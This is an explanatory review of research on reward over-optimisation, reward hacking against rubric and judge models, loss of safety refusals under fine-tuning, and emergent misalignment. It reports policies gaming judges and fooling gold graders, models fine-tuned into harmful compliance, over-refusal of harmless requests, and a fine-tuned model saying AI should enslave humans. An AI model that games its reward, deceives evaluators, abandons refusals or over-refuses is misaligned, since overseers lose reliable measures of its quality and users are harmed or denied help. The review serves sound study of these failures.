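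Gao and colleagues studied reinforcement learning alongside best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone. It generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The resulting KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even a choice among 1,000 answers gives a KL of only about 5.9. These formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

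The constant a describes the early improvement and b the strength of the later decline. Each method has its own values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n:

$$a - 2bd = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{a}{2b}$$

For reinforcement learning:

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

Take an invented reinforcement learning run with a = 1 and b = 0.5:

| Distance d | KL | Gain in gold reward |
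|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Under this formula, the gain always returns to zero when d reaches e (about 2.72) times its value at the peak. If d grows steadily with training, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would be back to its starting quality by about step 2,700.

The formulas describe the data well, but Gao and colleagues chose them by trying several forms, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, which is a stricter test than fitting existing data.

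In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a. Small changes in b matter because it is inside an exponential. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 in the invented run would move the peak from d = 2.72 to 4.48 and raise the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger one had less to gain because it started out better.

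### Which errors cause the fall?

A proxy can be wrong without causing any decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking of answers, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one.

Random noise isn't enough either. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average true reward rises with that score at a rate of

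$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of real improvement, but more optimisation still helps.

Answer quality declines only if the reward model's errors favour the answers that training moves towards. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the comparison data, so the reward model learns to score them higher. The policy then produces longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues think that such errors, which occur outside the range of the reward model's training data, cause most of the decline and are reflected in b. They link ordinary noise to a.

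The eventual fall is not guaranteed, as the constant and noise examples show. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in calling it a "structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified objective. The paper also cites an analysis of best-of-n by Khalaf and colleagues as evidence that a rise and fall is inevitable for many such methods, but *Optimizing the Score* lists steady improvement among the shapes that the same analysis allows.

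Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a limited set of examples. Training their reward models for four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold reward than training for one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher gold reward.

### Staying close to the starting model

Many developers subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward to discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty acted like early stopping, because it made the policy settle at a smaller KL without changing the gold reward at any given KL. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward at a given KL, although they warn that these results may be sensitive to the training settings.

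This makes sense, since the penalty doesn't correct the proxy's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge for that reason. Another approach steers training towards policies for which the proxy is more accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients, which favours flat regions of the reward surface. The proxy tended to be more accurate there, and the method outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments. Weight perturbation, a remedy for robust overfitting, also works by favouring flat regions.

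Developers can also collect new comparisons during the run and retrain the reward model on the policy's current answers. If they do this k times at equal distances, and a and b never change, the formula becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

The extra term, bd log k, delays and raises the peak. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe experiments in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but each round helped less than the last, so a and b probably don't stay constant.

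### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where σ is the function used in the Bradley–Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point.

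In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew. When β allowed large changes, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch, so the decline didn't depend on repeating data. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

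Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so the experiment supports a rise followed by a fall but can't determine the curve's exact shape.

There is no separate proxy to exploit here, so something else must explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of answers in the data, so it doesn't control the probabilities of other answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other ranking it below. The loss is lowest when these two answers are equally probable. The policy can give each a probability of 50%, or it can give almost all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged,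 and split the rest equally between the first two. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability to answers outside the data.

For a model of a given size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the model's implied preferences was clearly related to the quality of its summaries.

### Two judges and a rubric

Newer training often replaces the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The rubric makes the standard explicit, but the judge can still give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet.

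In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on medical and science questions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, judged the training answers. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's grades were the proxy score, and Sonnet's were the gold score. Sonnet cost 20 times as much, so using it at every training step would have been expensive.

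In the medical run, both scores rose until the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240. The gold score then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell almost 22 points to about 46% by step 600. Meanwhile, the reward on training questions averaged 98.0% in the medical run and 94.8% in the science run over the last 200 steps.

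Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar peak with a different policy, Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy's score on a medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, the policy kept improving to the end of the run. Of the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit, the share that three stronger judges unanimously rejected grew from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger training judge.

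The start of the decline may depend on how easily the policy can find a judge's weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test system that gives judges known biases. In an experiment of this kind in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), policies began exploiting six of eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

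### Could the gold judge be at fault?

The gold judge is a language model too, and it may be too strict or too generous. Suppose its score at checkpoint t is the true quality Q_t plus an error c_t. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

$$(Q_2 - Q_1) + (c_2 - c_1)$$

If the error is constant, the second bracket is zero. A judge that always marks ten points too low shifts the whole curve down by ten points but can't turn a rise into a fall. The same is true of the proxy judge, so constant biases can't make the two curves diverge. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the divergence over time rather than the size of the gap at any one checkpoint.

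The gold score could fall without any loss of quality if the gold judge's error changed during training. For example, the policy might drift towards long, heavily formatted answers, and the judge might mark that style too harshly even if the content were as good as before. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out from the curves, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. That looks like a real loss of quality, though part of the fall in the science score may come from answers being cut off.

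The error can also change in the other direction and hide a decline. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the proxy and gold experiment with language models as judges. When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, the gold score rose and then fell at every judge size. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but a KL penalty did not prevent it. When the training judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning to reason before scoring, the gold score kept rising. But in the case that Liu and colleagues inspected by hand, the policy had learned to write answers that failed to do the task and still fooled the gold judge. These answers also beat a commercial model's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark with a different judge.

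Both judges may also miss a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after medical training with the stronger judge. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. A gold score based on a rubric may therefore peak later than answer quality does, or not show the decline at all.

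### Changing the target during training

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the decline by removing a random part of the rubric at each step, so that a stock opening that satisfies "well-organized" would no longer earn a reward every time. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable, and evaluation still uses the full rubric. On average, this dropout changes only the scale of the reward differences between answers, and the training method then removes that change in scale. But dropout also makes the reward noisier, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

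The table gives the gold scores for Qwen3-8B. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Medical, peak to late average (%) | Fall (points) | Science, peak to late average (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 to 28.2 | 3.0 | 67.5 to 50.4 | 17.1 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 to 29.2 | 1.7 | 69.4 to 56.8 | 12.6 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 to 30.1 | 1.4 | 69.8 to 57.4 | 12.4 |

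Dropout hardly changed the peak on the medical questions and helped mainly afterwards. On science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak to step 600 with the full rubric. Dropping half the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points, so about three quarters of it remained. The advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended the runs to two epochs. On the medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria made the late average slightly lower than with the full rubric.

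Most settings had only one run, which makes the medical result uncertain. The exception was a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which was trained twice on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. The two runs had late averages of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric. The 3.1-point difference between runs with identical settings is larger than the 8B model's 1.9-point improvement. The 7-point improvement on science is harder to attribute to chance.

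Rubrics often state the same requirement in several ways, so a duplicate can keep rewarding a shortcut after one version is removed. Dropping similar criteria together raised the 8B model's average score late in training by a further 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on science. These gains are also small compared with the difference between the repeated runs.

### How far can the preference data support training?

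The amount of comparison data limits how much a policy can gain from moving away from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified problem. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain scales roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Their model assumes a large pool of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The comparisons cover pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the starting policy doesn't favour better answers. Under these assumptions, the average gain is at most

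$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Two separate limits produce this result. The first comes from the KL budget K. For any t > 0, a policy within this budget can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about answers outside the comparisons. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of these roughly 2pM answers is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. A well-chosen set of comparisons can provably achieve a gain of the same order, even when the labels are noisy.

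This implies that training should stop when K is about log(pM). Stopping earlier gives up some of the possible gain, and going further can't raise the limit on that gain. If pM is 10,000, the stopping point is about 9.2. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 11.5. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as it did for Gao and colleagues, the run can be only about 12% longer.

The theorem predicts that the gold reward levels off rather than falls. The ideal proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected reward given the comparisons, so an answer with no relevant data gets the average score. With this proxy, the expected proxy and gold rewards are equal, so a larger KL budget can't reduce the gold reward. The harm must come from a proxy that gives answers high scores based on too little evidence.

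Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no added noise and about 0.95 to 0.96 when they did. The fit held even though the real rewards weren't normally distributed. But for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well.

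These experiments chose or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so they don't show when a reinforcement learning run should stop. The value of p is also unknown in practice. Developers can use the rule to estimate how much further a policy could move with more data, but they still need a trusted score to find the peak of a particular run.

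## How does later fine-tuning erode safety behaviour?

When a company fine-tunes a chat model on its own documents or on mathematics problems, the loss usually doesn't measure safety. The updates can therefore weaken refusals the model learned earlier, an effect called safety forgetting.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on even harmless data can erode a model's safety behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open chat model, on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with answers. Afterwards both models gave more harmful responses on average. A company that screens its training data for harmful examples could therefore still end up with a less safe model.

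### How quickly refusals weaken

How quickly fine-tuning erodes safety behaviour depends heavily on the data. *Safety Offset Learning* tracked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, or about four passes through 1,000 examples. Ordinary Alpaca examples had almost no effect, and at the end of the run the model responded to 4% of harmful requests without using a refusal phrase. Another set of examples was just as harmless in content, but its questions were worded so that the original model was inclined to refuse them. After training on ordinary helpful answers to these questions, the model responded to 94% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase.

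That 94% overstates the harm, since a response can contain no refusal phrases and still give no dangerous help. A judge model scored the responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), and the average was 2.56 at step 300 and 2.47 at step 1,000. Most of the damage therefore came within the first 300 steps, and it had barely decreased by step 1,000.

Other versions of the data had a temporary effect. In one run, harmful compliance rose early and had largely disappeared by step 300, although the model was still training on the same examples.

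A small share of openly harmful examples weakens safety behaviour far more than ordinary data does. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three epochs on 5,000 examples, mostly news articles to sort by topic. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 7% before fine-tuning and 8% after fine-tuning with no harmful examples. It was 93% with 250 harmful examples and 95% with 500.

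The training objective may matter too. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics with budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared six objectives:

- plain supervised fine-tuning
- DPO
- ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with preference pairs like those in DPO
- supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty
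- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control label before each prompt
- inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request

The training objectives gave similar attack success rates up to 50,000 tokens, but the rates differed by 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. Under a jailbreak that asks the model to play an unrestricted character, attack success rose fastest with plain fine-tuning and DPO, and was lowest with ORPO at large token counts. At 800,000 tokens, the attack success rate was 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. The model trained with ORPO solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while the one trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5%.

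The paper's averages support only part of this ranking. Averaged across all budgets and five jailbreaks, attack success after the mathematics training was 6.8% with ORPO and 8.5% with plain fine-tuning, but 10.1% with inoculation prompting and 11.5% with the KL penalty. On the other three datasets, the differences between objectives were within the margin of error. ORPO and DPO also had unsafe answers among their rejected examples, so they received safety training that plain fine-tuning did not. Each budget seems to have been a separate run, so the curves don't strictly follow a single model through training.

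Other safety metrics changed later or hardly at all. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked the models questions about narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic traits. With plain fine-tuning, the models' agreement with these traits did not clearly rise until 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. Their scores for truthfulness and gender bias stayed mostly stable.

### How much do the measurements vary?

A change in safety between two checkpoints may be partly due to chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using 150 checkpoints. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca, saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and recorded the share of 440 unsafe requests that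 each checkpoint fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Models trained on the same data with the same settings therefore differed by up to about 40 requests.

Some of this spread comes from the way models generate text. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one. Fraser and colleagues found that scores varied between seeds even at zero, where the seed is the only source of variation. At 0.7, repeated tests of the same checkpoint also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. The higher temperature made no clear difference to average harm for Mistral. It raised the average for Llama, but the ranges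 overlapped so much that a researcher with only one run could have reached the opposite conclusion.

Earlier studies disagreed about how training for more epochs affects harmfulness. Qi and colleagues reported that it fell slightly between one and five epochs, while Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues found in 2024 that it tended to rise. In the runs by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness either kept rising after the first epoch or stayed at its higher level.

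Harm rose far less when Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the original answers with ones generated by Llama itself. After one epoch on the self-generated version of Dolly, the model was slightly safer than at the start. Fine-tuning alone therefore isn't enough to cause the loss of safety, and something about the original answers must contribute.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions without instruction training, which leaves some doubt about the starting point. If the experiments used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions at all, rather than from lost refusals.

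OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became safer after fine-tuning through the company's own service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after the training.

### Refusals depend on the first few words

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. A response that starts with "I cannot" almost always becomes a refusal, while one that starts by answering the question tends to continue answering. Qi and colleagues later argued that safety training mostly changes these first few tokens, so a small shift in their probabilities can change the whole response.

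Refusals tend to begin with the same words. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among its responses to harmless requests appeared in only about 1% of them.

Wang and colleagues tracked the scores a model gives to refusal-related tokens at the first four positions of its response. During five epochs of standard fine-tuning, the scores collapsed at all four. To test whether such tokens affect safety, the researchers also changed the scores by hand in Qwen2.5-7B, which hasn't had chat training. Raising the scores of 50 refusal-related tokens cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of 50 random tokens made little difference. But completely blocking the 50 refusal-related tokens raised attack success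 only to 41.5%, so the model could often avoid a harmful answer without them.

Zhang and colleagues found that teaching a model to refuse later in a response hardly helped its safety survive fine-tuning, which suggests that shallow training isn't the main problem. They trained three models this way using fixed refusals, then fine-tuned them on harmless data. Afterwards, 76%, 85% and 82% of the models' responses were harmful, compared with 75%, 87% and 80% with ordinary refusal training.

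The first-words account also doesn't explain why training on harmless questions affects how a model responds to harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* suggests that the effect depends on what the model can learn from the examples. In two of its datasets, the original model refused similar shares of the harmless questions (94% and 91%), but attacks succeeded 5% of the time after training on one and 69% after training on the other. The questions in the dataset with the 5% rate had a predictable surface feature that those in the other dataset lacked, so the model could learn to disregard that feature without becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

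### Overlap and curvature in the weights

Another explanation concerns the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. If g is the gradient of the task loss, s the gradient of a loss that measures safety, and η the learning rate, then one small step changes the safety loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\; s \cdot g$$

A fine-tuning step makes safety worse when the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the safety loss point in opposing directions, and has no immediate effect on safety when they are at right angles.

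*Safety Offset Learning* looked for a related kind of overlap by comparing weight changes after 25 steps in one part of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The changes from the damaging examples had similarities of 0.14 and 0.30 with those from two openly harmful datasets. Ordinary harmless examples, which did little damage, scored almost the same (0.11 and 0.29). The difference was clearer in the 5% of weights where the damaging and ordinary runs differed most. There, the damaging examples scored 0.13 and the ordinary ones 0.04 for one harmful dataset, and 0.23 and 0.20 for the other. This is weak evidence of overlap, and it suggests that similarity across all the weights is a poor warning sign.

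A theory from early 2026 adds that fine-tuning can drift into safety-sensitive directions even if it starts at right angles to them, because the task loss is curved. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let u be a direction in which small changes quickly damage refusals, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, which describes its curvature. If t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, gradient descent moves the weights by about

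$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} H g$$

If g has no component along u, only the second term moves the weights in that direction, by (t²/2) uᵀHg. When the original model is at a minimum of the safety loss, the loss grows with the square of this movement. With κ for the sharpness of the minimum,

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx \frac{\kappa}{2}\left(\frac{t^2}{2}\,u^{\top} H g\right)^2 = \frac{\kappa}{8}\left(u^{\top} H g\right)^2 t^4$$

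Under this quartic law, training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. The law holds only if safety depends on a few sharp directions, the task gradient at first avoids them, and the curvature turns later updates towards them. If the gradient has a component along u from the start, the damage grows with t² instead. Both formulas hold only early in a run, while the curvature stays roughly constant.

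A quartic curve is nearly flat at first and then steep, so a loss of safety that followed one could look sudden and late. The checkpoints from Fraser and colleagues are too far apart to test this, because much of the damage had occurred by the end of the first epoch.

### How the new data differ from the model's own answers

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, relate changes in the weights to changes in what the model writes. Let S be the probability that a model responds safely, *a* the distribution of its next word in safe responses, and *u* the same distribution in unsafe ones. Overall, the model's next word then has the distribution m = Sa + (1 − S)u. Let *p* be the distribution in the training data. In the simplest form of their result, which ignores similarities between words and between prompts, a training step changes S in proportion to

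$$S(1-S)\,(a-u)\cdot(p-m)$$

The part containing *p*, which they call the driving force, depends on whether the training data look more like the model's safe or unsafe responses. The part containing *m*, the rebound force, pushes against the model's current behaviour. If safe and unsafe responses use different words, the rebound force is

$$-S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i u_i^2$$

The sums are large when responses are uniform. Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe responses are spread evenly over ten openings. If all safe responses begin the same way, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If they are spread evenly over ten openings too, it is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, so uniform refusals should disappear faster than varied ones.

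Huang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to be safe, using four datasets that ranged from a single refusal template to answers in many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful responses or on Alpaca. Among models that started out equally safe, those with more uniform safety training became unsafe faster, even when fine-tuned on Alpaca. The results fit the theory, but the experiments don't measure the two forces, which would be impractical in models of this size. The theory also assumes that the way training on one example affects other outputs stays fairly stable during the run.

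The formula could also explain the result with self-generated answers in the study by Fraser and colleagues. When the training data come from the model itself, *p* equals *m* and the expected change is zero. The geometric account also predicts no change on average, because the average task gradient is then zero, so this experiment doesn't show which account is right.

Safety training can have some lasting effect even after a model stops refusing harmful requests. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until safety returned to its original level, and then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training the first time relearned safe behaviour faster. Emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training, also developed faster in models that had learned it before.

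### Are poor training settings to blame?

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the loss is avoidable. After standard fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 15.96% of harmful requests. With a better learning rate, batch size and number of batches per update, the figure fell to 4.62%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, adjusting these settings lowered compliance with harmful requests from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

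The learning rate may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about the number of epochs. Kim and colleagues found that at a high learning rate, attack success jumped early and stayed high regardless of how long training lasted. At a lower rate, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with similar helpfulness.

Weight averaging reduced attack success further, to 2.70% on Dolly and 3.08% on Alpaca. It isn't clear why it works so well. In the paper's formula, each new average consists of 25% of the old average and 75% of the current weights, though elsewhere the paper gives the old average's share as 10%. With a 25% share, the original weights would make up only 1.6% of the average after three steps, which seems too little to preserve refusals through a whole run. By comparison, weight averages in adversarial training typically cover about a thousand steps. The actual program may mix in the original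 weights differently.

The improvements were smaller against harder attacks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate was 57.5% after standard fine-tuning, 48.9% with tuned settings and 37.3% with weight averaging. The original model may also be vulnerable to some of these requests, so fine-tuning did not necessarily cause all of the remaining failures.

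The choice of data mattered as much as the settings. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, attack success was 0.0% and the MT-Bench score was 4.83, so poor settings alone can't explain why fine-tuning on Dolly did so much more harm.

Some of Kim and colleagues' results fit the geometric account. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at noise levels that barely affected helpfulness. Models that had moved further from their original weights also tended to be less safe. Both accounts therefore imply that refusals survive only within a narrow range of weights, but they differ on whether a model has to leave that range to learn the task.

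The evidence so far can't settle this, because MT-Bench doesn't measure how well a model has learned Dolly. A run that changed the model very little could keep both its helpfulness and its safety. A better test would compare runs with different settings once they reach the same loss on held-out Dolly examples. In the curvature argument, the path depends on the learning rate times the number of steps, so a lower rate with proportionally more steps should do about the same damage. If large, unstable steps are the problem, the lower rate should be safer at the same task loss. Testing safety every few steps early in the run would also show whether the damage grows with the second or fourth power of training time.

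### What protects refusals, and at what cost?

The most direct remedy is to keep some safety examples in the training data. Research on continual learning, which studies how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, calls this rehearsal. A-GEM uses the safety examples differently. At each step it computes the safety gradient s, and if the task gradient g points against it, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

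$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\,s \qquad \text{if } g \cdot s < 0$$

The table shows the results from Kim and colleagues for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly.

| Method | Uses safety data | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | No | 15.96 | 4.46 |
| l2 penalty | No | 14.42 | 3.81 |
| Rehearsal | Yes | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.58 | 3.81 |
| Tuned settings | No | 4.62 | 4.89 |
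| Weight averaging | No | 2.70 | 4.33 |

In continual learning, an l2 penalty usually keeps the weights close to their original values. Here it lowered helpfulness as much as A-GEM did but barely protected refusals, which suggests that the direction of the weight change matters more than its size. A-GEM's success fits that view but doesn't show whether curvature is involved. Because A-GEM recomputes the safety gradient at every step, it can also correct a conflict that develops during the run.

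Safety data can make a model refuse too much. On complex but harmless prompts, the model's score fell from 80.5% with standard fine-tuning to 67.6% with A-GEM, although some of that drop may reflect worse answers rather than more refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* reports an extreme case in which every training example had the same refusal as its answer. Attack success was zero, but the model also refused all 200 harmless test requests. A model trained with 154 different refusals still refused 66.5% of those requests, compared with 3% before training. Attack success alone would not have revealed the over-refusal in either model.

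Extra harmless data is a poor substitute for safety data. *Safety Offset Learning* added up to 2,000 mathematics or summarisation examples to 1,000 damaging ones. The attack success rate stayed at 79% or higher in every mixture except one, where it was 56%.

Wang and colleagues instead penalise changes only in the probabilities of refusal-related tokens. In the mathematics run with 10% harmful data, this lowered attack success on HarmBench from 94.5% to 29.5%, while accuracy on the task fell only from 81.7% to 80.9%. In the news run, it lowered attack success from 95.0% to 13.5%, compared with 73.0% for a penalty on all tokens. However, they didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, which a penalty that favours refusal words might increase.

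Developers can also change the original safety training so that it lasts longer. Zhang and colleagues replaced fixed refusals with responses that explain what is wrong with each request, in wording the model was already likely to produce. These responses needed much smaller changes to the weights. For the same harmful prompts, the gradient in the model's output layer was about an eighth as large as for a fixed refusal.

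They trained three models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge model rated harmful before and after the Alpaca fine-tuning.

| Model | Fixed refusals, before to after (%) | Rise (points) | Natural responses, before to after (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
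| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 to 74.8 | 25.6 | 28.8 to 58.7 | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 to 86.5 | 62.6 | 10.5 to 70.1 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 to 79.8 | 38.0 | 35.1 to 60.6 | 25.5 |

The models with natural responses ended 16 to 19 points safer than those with fixed refusals, but they still gave harmful responses most of the time. In a separate test of Llama, the two versions refused harmless requests at about the same rate. For Qwen, harm rose more with natural responses than with fixed refusals, so the advantage of natural responses came entirely from Qwen being safer before the last stage. Only Llama clearly retained more of its safety with natural responses.

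Preference training made models safer at first but didn't stop later fine-tuning from eroding that safety. After safety training with DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 0.06% of requests. After further fine-tuning on Alpaca, it did so for 75.4%, or 71.3% when the preferred answers in the DPO training were natural ones. In *Safety Offset Learning*, however, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed almost as safe after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The two experiments used different models, training settings and measures of harm. The original safety training may also explain part of the difference, since Meta had trained the Llama model for safety before release, while the Mistral model's safety training used only the researchers' 10,000 prompts.

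## Does emergent misalignment appear before or after the task is learned?

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in early 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe the original experiment and several later ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, with no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to programming 20% of the time, up from 0% before fine-tuning. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans.

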